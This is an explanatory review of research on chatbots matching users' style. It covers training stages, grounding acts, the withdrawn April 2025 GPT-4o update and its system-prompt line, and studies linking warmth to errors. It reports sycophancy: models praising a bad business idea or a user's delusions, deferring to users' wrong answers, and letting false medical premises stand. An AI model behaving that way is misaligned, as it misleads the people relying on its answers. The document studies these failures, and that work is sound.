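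MiniMax-M2.5 also judged replies from two versions of Llama 3.1 (2024), one trained on replies written with the user's background and habits in view and the other on replies written without them. The first version won 57 per cent of the comparisons, but its replies were less than half as long. After a correction for length, its share fell to 49 per cent, so the judge may have preferred shorter answers.

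### Training on users who write differently

*PersonaFactory* gives clearer evidence about example answers. Doan and colleagues suspected that chatbots fail to adjust to users partly because their training conversations contain only one sort of user, who writes long, tidy, standard prose. They created more than 740,000 user profiles, with details such as age, occupation, typing errors, capitalization and emoji use. They had a model rewrite the user's messages in existing conversations to fit a profile, while keeping the request, and write new replies to suit.

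The model that wrote the new replies had access to the profile, but the researchers left the profile out of the training data. A model trained on these conversations could therefore learn to adapt only from the messages.

Researchers trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter base model Apertus 1.5 on 79,817 rewritten conversations and another on the originals. Both copies then answered 300 new requests, each phrased in the styles of 12 users. For each request, the researchers calculated how closely the formality and emoji use of the replies followed those of the messages.

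| Measure | Trained on original conversations | Trained on rewritten conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of formality | 0.378 | 0.463 |
| Correlation of emoji use | 0.125 | 0.392 |
| Variety of style across the 12 users | 0.227 | 0.325 |
| Similarity of content to the reply to the plain request | 0.829 | 0.826 |

The figures are averages over three training runs of each kind, and they compare two separately trained models. The gap between 0.125 and 0.392 is therefore a difference between training sets, not a change in one model after tuning. The second model followed users' style more closely, but the content of its replies was as stable as the first model's.

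The two training sets differ in their replies as well as in the users' style, because newer models wrote fresh replies for the rewritten set. Doan and colleagues trained another copy on fresh replies to the original messages. Its scores for formality and emoji would have separated the two influences, but they do not report those scores.

A smaller experiment in the same work suggests that models can learn to mirror users even when the training replies were written without instructions to do so. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 on conversations with restyled user messages and replies from Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, which were given no description of the user and no instructions about style. Its correlations reached 0.51 for formality and 0.40 for emoji, compared with 0.18 and 0.12 for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. The most likely explanation is that Gemma and Ministral already mirrored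 users who wrote distinctively, and Llama learned to do the same from their replies.

These results don't establish over-convergence, because the researchers did not measure how closely people's replies follow the same messages. They do show that training on example answers can teach a model to match users more, even without raters or preference training. The original Llama's low scores are consistent with training on messages from users who all wrote alike, which would teach a model little about varying its style.

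### Checking, acknowledging and asking

People also adapt to their partners by making sure they have understood them. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three types of these moves, called grounding acts. A clarifying question checks what the partner meant ("Did you mean the first one?"), a follow-up question asks for more about something already clear, and an acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

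The researchers took 100 emotional-support conversations, 100 English lessons and 100 appeals for charity. For every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write its own version of the turn. Its replies were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The table shows the share of turns with each act in the emotional-support conversations, where the researchers tested more models.

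| Speaker | Follow-up questions (%) | Acknowledgements (%) | Clarifying questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral after example answers | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 with instructions to use these acts | 42.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, themselves to separate the stages. They saved ten versions while training it on example answers and ten more during preference training with DPO. For each version, they measured how much more often than chance its grounding acts fell in the same places as people's.

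Training on example answers did not consistently change this agreement. Preference training lowered it for all three acts, and agreement fell as the model received more of this training (correlations of −0.70 to −0.89). Results for a set of Llama 7B models trained on human feedback were similar.

Preference training made Mistral's acknowledgements, such as "I understand", more common, however. They rose from about the human rate to about one and a half times that rate, while coinciding less often with people's. The margins of error are wide, but the training seems to have begun to exaggerate this feature. Explicit instructions had a similar effect on GPT-3.5, raising its follow-up questions from well below the human rate to 50 per cent above it, with only a small improvement in where it asked them.

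The preference data probably explain the drop in follow-up questions. In UltraFeedback, the ratings used for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question would be preferred to one without about 42 per cent of the time.

Under the formula, with a β of 0.1, such a feature would fall from 20 per cent of replies to less than 1 per cent. Mistral's follow-up questions fell only from 20 to 16 per cent. The ratings cover many sorts of request, and their effect may be weaker in emotional support, where questions are more useful. Training may also stop well short of the optimum that the formula describes. Either way, the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

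Real conversations show some of the same habits. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, in which users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and models in 2 per cent. The paper summarises this as models being three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, but the comparison is between models and their own users. In a separate set of conversations, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns.

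The difference in follow-up questions is larger. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, while users talking to human assistants asked 1.7 times as many as their assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. The models also produced too many acknowledgements, which in this study include repeating the request, as in "I can help you write a story".

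Preference training can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that scores possible questions by whether they lead to a more accurate final answer, then uses DPO to train the model to ask only when necessary. The paper notes that clarifying questions remain rare in practice.

### How a house style can hide repetition

A model uses the same house style with every user, made up of overused constructions, stock acknowledgements and a steady level of formality. This style can persist even when the model is editing the user's own text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), when people asked models for only minimal edits to their essays, the models still increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent.

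A model with a fixed style varies its replies less from one user to the next, as in the table of contractions. This lowers any convergence score that depends on style, and may be one reason why instruction-tuned models usually matched their partner's function words less than base models did.

Repetition of the user's terms can rise at the same time. Raters want a reply to address the question, and one that repeats the question's key words looks as if it does, so raters can reward repetition even if they don't care about style. This would explain why the same instruction-tuned models repeated more of their partner's names. Agreement can rise too, because an opening such as GPT-4's "absolutely" agrees with the partner without matching the partner's manner.

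In Eberstadt's analysis of the DailyDialog replies, all eight instruction-tuned models stayed closer in meaning to the preceding turn than their base versions did, and all sixteen models stayed closer than people did. Tuning raised similarity in shared words for four of the eight model pairs and lowered it for the other four. This part of the analysis did not compare the replies with unrelated turns, so some of the closeness may come from staying on topic.

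By contrast, models imitated grammar less after tuning. For base models, the odds of using a grammatical rule were 3.2 times as high when the rule appeared in the turn they were answering as when it appeared in an unrelated turn. After tuning, they were 2.4 times as high.

A uniform house style should not cause the fall from 3.2 to 2.4, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the partner wrote and so leaves the ratio between the two cases unchanged. In the example with contractions, the odds after a casual message are 3.5 times those after a formal one, both before and after raters impose a fixed taste. The fall therefore suggests that tuned models respond less to their partner's grammar, as well as having stronger habits of their own. This evidence is indirect, because the figure averages over hundreds of rules and tuning may affect some more than others.

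A single convergence score does not show these differences, because a chatbot could match users' function words less than people do and still repeat users' terms and opinions more readily.

### Testing each stage of training

Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot cannot show which stage of training changed the model's behaviour. A better test would take one open model and give the same human dialogues to every version saved during pretraining, training on example answers, and preference training. Researchers could sample replies at temperature 1, apply the usual controls for length and chance, and compare each version's scores with those of the original speakers.

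If the base model already converged more than people did, the cause would lie in pretraining or in the unfamiliar chat format. If the excess first appeared after training on example answers, the likely cause would be the examples. If it appeared only after preference training, the likely cause would be the raters or the reward model. The test should measure convergence separately for function words, names, grammar and agreement, since tuning seems to increase it for some and reduce it for others.

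Shaikh and colleagues ran a test of this kind for grounding acts when they trained Mistral, but they did not measure whether the model's style matched its partner's. Suitable models include OLMo, which Juzek and Ward suggest, and Apertus, which Nieth and colleagues suggest. The developers of Apertus have made its whole training process open.

Two easier checks would test the raters directly. Researchers could check whether the chosen replies in a public preference dataset match the user's style more than the rejected ones do, as Shaikh and colleagues did for questions. They could also write the same answer in the user's style and in a neutral style, and compare the scores a reward model gives each version. If the matching version scored no higher for either casual or formal users, training with that reward model would not reward style matching.

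## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and written instructions to match the user

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. At the time, ChatGPT's system prompt included an instruction to match the way each user spoke. That instruction was older than the flattery, although one OpenAI employee at first blamed the prompt.

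### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* announced "subtle changes to the way [GPT-4o] responds", along with improvements to memory and problem-solving.

The changes were obvious to users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes conversations they posted. In one, a user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

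Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on "mirroring" and emotional reliance was not yet part of the checks. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

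### What user ratings contributed

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to the others used in training. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including some to memory and training data, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

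A new reward can have this effect even if the combined reward still discourages flattery. Suppose endorsing a bad idea lowers a reply's score by 1 point under the main reward and raises it by 0.6 under the users' ratings. If each signal counts for half, the penalty falls from 1 point to 0.2. Under the formula for preference training, with a β of 0.5, the odds of endorsement are about five times what they were under the main reward alone. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights or the separate effect of each change.

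The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. For example, a user may click thumbs-up because the reply praised their business plan. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had used the thumbs data as an additional reward, and said that using it at all was risky.

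This explains why the model agreed too readily, but it does not show that the model also began to write more like its users, because OpenAI published no measurements of style.

### "Try to match the user's vibe"

OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so the evidence for its wording comes from people who extracted it from the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared copies from before and after the change of 27 April. The older version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on, followed by "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking."

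The replacement dropped this instruction and included others to be warm but honest and direct, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), an entry in an online collection of extracted prompts, has a longer copy dated 28 April. That copy also includes instructions to be professional and to ask no more than one follow-up question unless the user wants more.

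Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI initially wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had found an "antidote". Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause. Other observers told him the line had been in the prompt much longer, and it was already there in late March, about four weeks before the update.

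The dates give a rough experiment with two versions of the model and two prompts.

| Period in 2025 | Model | Told to match the user? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March to 24 April | Earlier GPT-4o | Yes | No comparable outcry |
| 25 to 27 April | Updated GPT-4o | Yes | Widespread reports of flattery |
| Night of 27 April until the rollback | Updated GPT-4o | No | OpenAI expected much less harm |
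| After the rollback | Earlier GPT-4o | No, at least at first | OpenAI reported more balanced replies |

The instruction to match the user was the same in the first two periods but the model was different, so the instruction alone cannot explain the flattery. When OpenAI later removed that instruction, it also added one against flattery, so either change could have reduced the problem.

The instruction may still have made the new model worse. Suppose the earlier model endorsed bad plans in 5 per cent of replies with or without the instruction, while the updated model did so in 15 per cent without it and 40 per cent with it. Users would then have seen a sudden change when the model was updated and an improvement when the instruction was removed, as they did. OpenAI said the instruction was not the cause, which is evidence against a large effect, but it did not publish results for the updated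 model with only that instruction removed.

### Instructions as a fourth source of matching

Even if it did not cause the flattery, the old prompt shows that a chatbot may match its users because its developer told it to. Pretraining, preference training and decoding can also produce matching without an instruction. Of these four causes, an instruction is the easiest to change, and OpenAI replaced this one overnight.

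It is unknown how much the instruction to "match the user's vibe" changed ChatGPT's replies. When Durandard and colleagues explicitly told Llama 3 to copy the user's function-word rates, the effect was small. The ChatGPT instruction was looser, and a model could follow it with greetings, slang and emoji while using "the" and "of" as often as before. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also considered system prompts a blunt tool. According to VentureBeat, she told users that prompts could shape tone but could not reliably teach a model something as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully.

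Matching can also appear after a model update. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become more enthusiastic in its use of emoji, "perhaps particularly so if you use emoji in the conversation". The company did not say whether training or an instruction caused this, and users could not have told from the replies.

The instruction is an unlikely explanation for the WildChat results. WildChat's creators ran their own chat service, which sent users' messages to OpenAI's models through the API, the connection for outside developers. These messages bypassed the ChatGPT app, where the instruction applied, and the models could not draw on the app's memory of a user. This weakens Chen and colleagues' suggestion that hidden instructions or stored information helped to make GPT-4o's first replies so similar to users' opening messages.

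Some doubt remains because OpenAI may insert system messages into API conversations without developers knowing, according to its *Model Spec* (2025). This doubt does not apply to the open Llama and Gemma models in the human dialogues. Blevins and colleagues ran them with their own prompt, so ChatGPT's instruction played no part in any matching they found.

If the instruction worked, WildChat would underestimate how closely the ChatGPT app matched its users in early 2025. Researchers could check whether it worked by sending the same messages to GPT-4o with and without the instruction. They would need to score style and agreement separately, since the instruction could affect one without the other. Only OpenAI could test whether it made the withdrawn version more sycophantic.

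### What a user's manner may change

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave and is used as a target for training, but the models can still break its rules. It already discouraged sycophancy before April 2025, and *SpecEval* (2025) uses the GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between developers' rules and their models' behaviour.

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override the "root" rules in a conversation. Only OpenAI can change the rules at the next level. Outside developers can change the defaults below those, and users can change the next set of defaults by asking. Even a hint can override the lowest rules, called "guidelines". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

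This ranking determines how far a model may adapt without a request. A casual message is a hint, so it can justify a more casual reply when only a guideline would prevent one. The model may set aside a rule one level up only if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI also states that personalization in ChatGPT should never override anything above the guideline level. OpenAI kept that limit in the December 2025 version, and its summary of the 18 August 2026 revision mentions no change to it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models don't have to follow this limit, although OpenAI encourages them to.

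Other rules separate the manner of a reply from its content more directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes the February 2025 version, in which OpenAI wanted the model to be a "firm sounding board". A Techyes article about the same version reports that the model should give the same factual answer however a user phrases the question, and show empathy without faking emotions. In October 2025, OpenAI added examples in which the model acknowledges the feelings of people with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing those beliefs. The August 2026 revision clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises.

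By these standards, a model may answer a frightened user more gently than a curious one, but it should tell both the same thing about the risk. Emphasis is harder to regulate, since two replies can contain the same facts and leave readers with different impressions. OpenAI now tests how well its models follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for the Model Spec, which covers honesty and style among other things.

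Anthropic limits matching in the system prompt of its chatbot, Claude. In a November 2025 passage quoted by Willison, the company tells Claude that it need not apologise to needlessly insulting users and "can insist on kindness and dignity". This lets Claude keep its own manner when a user becomes hostile, which is called maintenance in accommodation theory. The lines Willison quotes from OpenAI's old prompt made no exception for hostile users. Taken literally, they applied to insults as much as to greetings, though other rules and training would have discouraged the model from matching an insult.

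Later instructions for ChatGPT included a different kind of adaptation. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy from August 2025, instructs the model to adjust its explanations to the user's apparent proficiency. People do something similar when they choose words they expect a child or a language learner to know. Such adjustment need not make the reply sound like the user. A beginner who writes in long, formal sentences might get short, plain ones back. OpenAI was still using instructions to make its models adapt in January 2026, when it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model "better at adapting its tone contextually".

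### Personality settings

After the rollback, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities. By September 2026, ChatGPT had a default personality and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. Saved memories, custom instructions and requests within a conversation can override parts of the chosen personality.

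OpenAI says these settings change how ChatGPT communicates, but not its abilities or safety rules. They also have less influence on text the user will pass on to someone else. A user who has chosen Friendly and asks for code should get ordinary code, and an email draft should suit the email's purpose.

OpenAI's examples suggest that a model's manner can affect what it tells the user. All seven personalities say yes when asked whether ants farm fungi, but they differ on whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. The default begins "Technically… maybe", Efficient begins "Possible but limited", and Candid begins "Short answer: not really". These answers may rest on the same facts about raccoons, but a user who reads only the first few words will get a different answer depending on the personality.

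Choosing a personality is also different from having the model match one's style. Someone who selects Professional and then writes "hiya, quick q" has asked for a reply unlike their own message. But if people tend to pick a personality that resembles their own writing, language style matching scores will rise even when the model doesn't adapt to how they phrase each message. To tell a chosen style from an imitated one, researchers who study newer ChatGPT logs would need to know each user's settings or compare the model's replies with others it wrote for the same user.

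## Does matching a user's style make a model less honest?

An honest speaker asserts only what they believe and does not create false impressions in other ways. Whether a language model believes anything is debatable, but researchers can use its answer to a neutral question as a stand-in for belief. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user adds, "I think it's Sydney." The second answer is dishonest in this sense because it contradicts the model's neutral answer. If the model answered "Sydney" both times, it would be mistaken but not dishonest.

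Matching a user's style could lead to dishonesty in four ways. The matching could suggest a rapport that doesn't exist. The model could adopt the user's beliefs along with their style. It could copy how confident the user sounds, and so misrepresent how sure it is. Finally, users might be more willing to believe wrong answers written in their own style. Each possibility needs its own evidence, since a chatbot could give a false impression of rapport while getting every fact right.

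### Rapport without regard

People match each other's style partly to win approval, and listeners often take it as a sign of regard. A user whose chatbot picks up their greetings and slang may draw the same conclusion, although a system can learn to do this from text or ratings without having regard for anyone. The user can therefore form a false impression even if every sentence in the reply is true.

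Whether matching creates a false impression depends on what the listener infers from it, whatever caused it. If Pickering and Garrod are right, much of the convergence between people is automatic priming, which does not depend on liking the listener. Convergence would then be an unreliable sign of regard in people too, but a model's matching could still mislead a user.

A stronger objection is that most users know they are talking to a machine. The salespeople in Taiwan who matched their customers' speech wanted to sell them something, and few customers would have mistaken this for friendship. Matching a user's style can also make an answer clearer, since someone who asks about a tax form in everyday words will probably understand an everyday answer better than a technical one. Using everyday words doesn't imply a relationship the way saying "I've missed talking to you" does.

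*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also separates manner from honesty. It defines a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that invites agreement or support, the model moves towards that cue, and the reply gives up independent judgement or leaves out a needed correction. Politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy are not enough on their own. Matching a user's style is therefore not sycophancy by itself, but it could still make users think the system cares about them.

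Researchers could test this by asking users of matching and non-matching chatbots what they think the system feels about them. The closest evidence comes from *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), in which people talked to either a friendly or a curt chatbot. Users found conversations with the friendly one more satisfying, but did not rate it significantly more natural and human-like. However, both chatbots kept a fixed style rather than matching the user's, and people can find a chatbot natural without thinking it feels anything about them.

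### Warmer models make more mistakes

The best evidence that a model's manner can affect its accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 conversations that users had donated to a public collection and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly, instructing it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5.

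The researchers tested each model before and after this training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the task. After the training, error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

They also extended the questions with sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, a relationship with the model or a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

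| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions.

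In controls run by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after a correction for length.

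The most informative control used the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three models trained on these replies did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Further training in itself therefore did not cause the damage. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, caused similar but smaller and less consistent damage.

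The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors even when the user expressed no belief for them to agree with. That is about two-thirds of the 11-point increase when the user expressed a false belief, so much of that increase was not due to sycophancy.

### Warmth is not convergence

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They trained models to be warm by using expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal wording and validating language. A model trained this way is warm to everyone, so it doesn't match the style of a user who writes an impersonal request such as "State the boiling point of ethanol at sea level".

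Validating language is also closer to agreement than matching someone's pronouns or sentence length is. A model that has learned to begin with "You're right to ask" needs only a small change to say "You're right". The experiment does not show which feature of the language caused the errors. If validation did, a model could use a casual user's slang without becoming less accurate.

If warm wording itself causes errors, a model that matches its users should make more errors with warm users and fewer with curt ones, though its average accuracy might not change. In one of the experiment's conditions, the user expressed closeness to the model, so a warm reply suited the message better. The gap in errors between warm and original models did not differ significantly from the gap on plain questions. This is only slight evidence against an effect of matching, because the researchers added just a short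 statement to each question.

Models agree with users more than people do, at least when giving personal advice. In a study described by Stanford University (2026), models endorsed the user's position 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. The prompts included 2,000 based on Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Choosing such posts lowers the human rate of endorsement, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary disputes. A model can also agree too much without matching the user's style, for example by replying formally to a casual user while endorsing everything they propose.

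### When a user's opinion is evidence

A user may know something relevant, so a model can reasonably change its answer after hearing the user's opinion without being sycophantic. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares models' changes of belief with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability someone should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence.

Suppose a model puts the chance that a negotiation will end in a deal at 40 per cent. It also estimates that one side would offer a concession in 60 per cent of negotiations that end in a deal and 30 per cent of those that don't. After a concession, Bayes' rule gives

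(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.57

A model that now answers 57 per cent is consistent with its own earlier estimates, even if they were poor. Because the method checks for this consistency, it works for moral and cultural judgements that have no agreed answer. Northeastern University's *The AI industry has a problem* gives the example of someone who decides not to go to a close friend's wedding in another state, despite being invited by the bride. The researchers asked models whether such a decision was moral, and tested whether the answer changed when the user had made it.

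*BASIL* compares three versions of each question: one with no opinion, one with a named stranger's opinion, and one with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The difference between the last two shows how much extra weight the model gives an opinion because it is the user's. Atwell and colleagues measure this in log odds, where a shift of 0.624 multiplies the odds by e^0.624, or 1.87. The last column of the table shows what this extra weight would do to a probability of 50 per cent.

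| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user's opinion | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.264 | 0.351 | 59% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 52% |

All six models gave the user's opinion extra weight, but the effect was small in the two commercial models. Adding a stranger's opinion to the question shifted GPT-4o mini's answers four times as much as then attributing that opinion to the user. A study that compared only the first and last versions of the question would have counted both shifts as sycophancy.

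The paper's results are more mixed than Northeastern University's account, which says that conforming to the user significantly increases errors in the models' reasoning. When the researchers asked directly for probabilities, the user's opinion significantly increased the overall departure from Bayes' rule only in the two Llama models. The departures already averaged about 30 percentage points across the six models, and the user's opinion added about one point.

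The paper reports larger errors when a model had overreacted to the evidence and then moved further towards the user, but this follows from how the researchers selected those cases. A probability that is already too high must become less accurate if it rises. When a model had underreacted, agreeing with the user usually brought its estimate closer to the correct probability by accident.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a related pattern in GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much newer models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as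 an expert or a reference work. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models still gave suggested answers that they rejected when nobody suggested them. Because the audience made little difference, this failure looks more like gullibility than an attempt to please a listener. However, training on users' ratings could have taught the models to defer regardless of who reads the answer, so the result does not rule out that approval helped create the habit.

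Making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at accepting corrections. In a test where half of the user's suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. But Opus 5 adopted only 27 per cent of suggestions from a reliable source, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. In open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models' other abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

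Matching a user's style and matching their beliefs may have a common cause. Earlier text influences both the words a model chooses and the answers it gives, so models that respond strongly to context may do more of both. The two would then go together without either causing the other, and training a model to stop using a user's slang would not make it better at resisting the user's mistakes.

### Letting a false assumption stand

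Philosophers of language use "accommodation" in a different sense, which concerns beliefs directly. David Lewis observed in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) that people can add assumptions to a conversation without stating them. Someone who says "All Fred's children are asleep" takes for granted that Fred has children. If nobody objects, the conversation proceeds as if everyone had accepted that he does. Lewis called this accommodation and contrasted it with baseball, where the count stays at three balls even if the batter walks to first base as though it were four.

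Accommodating a user's assumption saves time when the assumption is true, but when it is false, a model can mislead the user without saying anything false. Suppose a user asks, "How long should I soak these mushrooms to get the poison out?" The reply "Most people soak mushrooms for half an hour" could be true, but it leaves the user believing that soaking makes poisonous mushrooms safe.

Models often fail to challenge users' false assumptions. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues had three cancer physicians assess models' answers to real patients' questions. The answers were generally accurate, but the models often failed to recognize or address false assumptions in the questions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) used political claims so obviously false that the researchers expected people to reject them directly.

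Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that consistently complied with illogical medical requests, although they had the information needed to challenge them. Ignorance doesn't explain this compliance, which is closer to dishonesty than a gap in knowledge would be.

In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026), Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky connect these failures with Lewis's idea. Epistemic vigilance means checking whether a speaker is reliable and a claim is plausible before accepting it. The three researchers found that some of the same factors affect accommodation in models and in people, including whether the assumption is the main point of the message, how the speaker words it and how reliable the source seems. Adding the phrase "wait a minute" made models challenge false assumptions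 more often. English speakers use this phrase to object to something another person has taken for granted, as in "Wait a minute, I didn't know Fred had children."

Matching a user's words could most easily become matching their beliefs when a model repeats the user's name for something. Suppose a tenant asks how to respond to "my landlord's deposit scam", and a model replies, "To challenge the deposit scam, start by writing to your landlord." By repeating the tenant's noun, the reply presupposes that there was a scam. In Brennan and Clark's terms, the tenant and the model now have a conceptual pact, an agreement about how to think of the dispute. A reply about "the deposit your landlord kept" would answer the question without taking a side.

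Function words carry much less of this risk. Using "the" or "of" as often as the tenant does implies nothing about the landlord. In the WildChat logs, ChatGPT imitated its users more than they imitated it, and the difference was largest for nouns, the kind of word most likely to carry an assumption. But most of those nouns were neutral, such as "code" and "file". Nobody appears to have tested whether models that repeat more of a user's loaded terms also challenge fewer of the user's assumptions.

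### Copying how sure the user sounds

Suppose a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 70 per cent of the time. If it gives two users the same answer, but tells a confident user that it is "definitely" right and a hesitant one that it is "possibly" right, it gives at least one of them a false impression of how reliable the answer is.

Researchers have mostly tested whether a user's certainty changes a model's answer, which is a slightly different question. Atwell and colleagues ran a small test of this on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The model's estimate moved towards the user's view by 0.48 (apparently in log-odds) when the prompt said that the user "thinks" something would happen, and by 1.11 when it said the user was "pretty sure". More than half of that increase also appeared when the opinion was a stranger's, so the model seems to have treated confidence partly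 as evidence.

Sycophancy also depends on how a user phrases a message. *SWAY* (2026) describes a method for measuring how the commitment expressed in a prompt affects sycophancy. It cites experiments from the same year in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more so when users wrote in the first person. A model may therefore be more likely to wrongly confirm the time for a user who writes "I'm certain the train leaves at nine" than for one who asks "Does the train leave at nine?"

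None of these results shows that a model's tone copies the user's. To test for copying, researchers would have to separate it from reasonable updating, since a confident user may be more likely to be right. When a model disagrees with a confident user, updating should make it sound less sure of its own answer, whereas copying the user's tone would make it sound more sure. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 70 per cent chance of being right and the user's answer 30 per cent. If confident users assert an answer one and a half times as often when it is right as when it is wrong, the model's confidence in its own answer should fall to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.5), or 61 per cent.

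Researchers could measure tone with word lists such as those in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), which contain 65 expressions of certainty, including "undoubtedly", and 70 hedges, including "perhaps". Some of the listed words have other uses, so people would need to check a sample of the replies. For example, "must" is part of an instruction in "You must restart the computer", and "could" often just describes an option. Researchers would also need to compare how sure replies sound with how often they are right.

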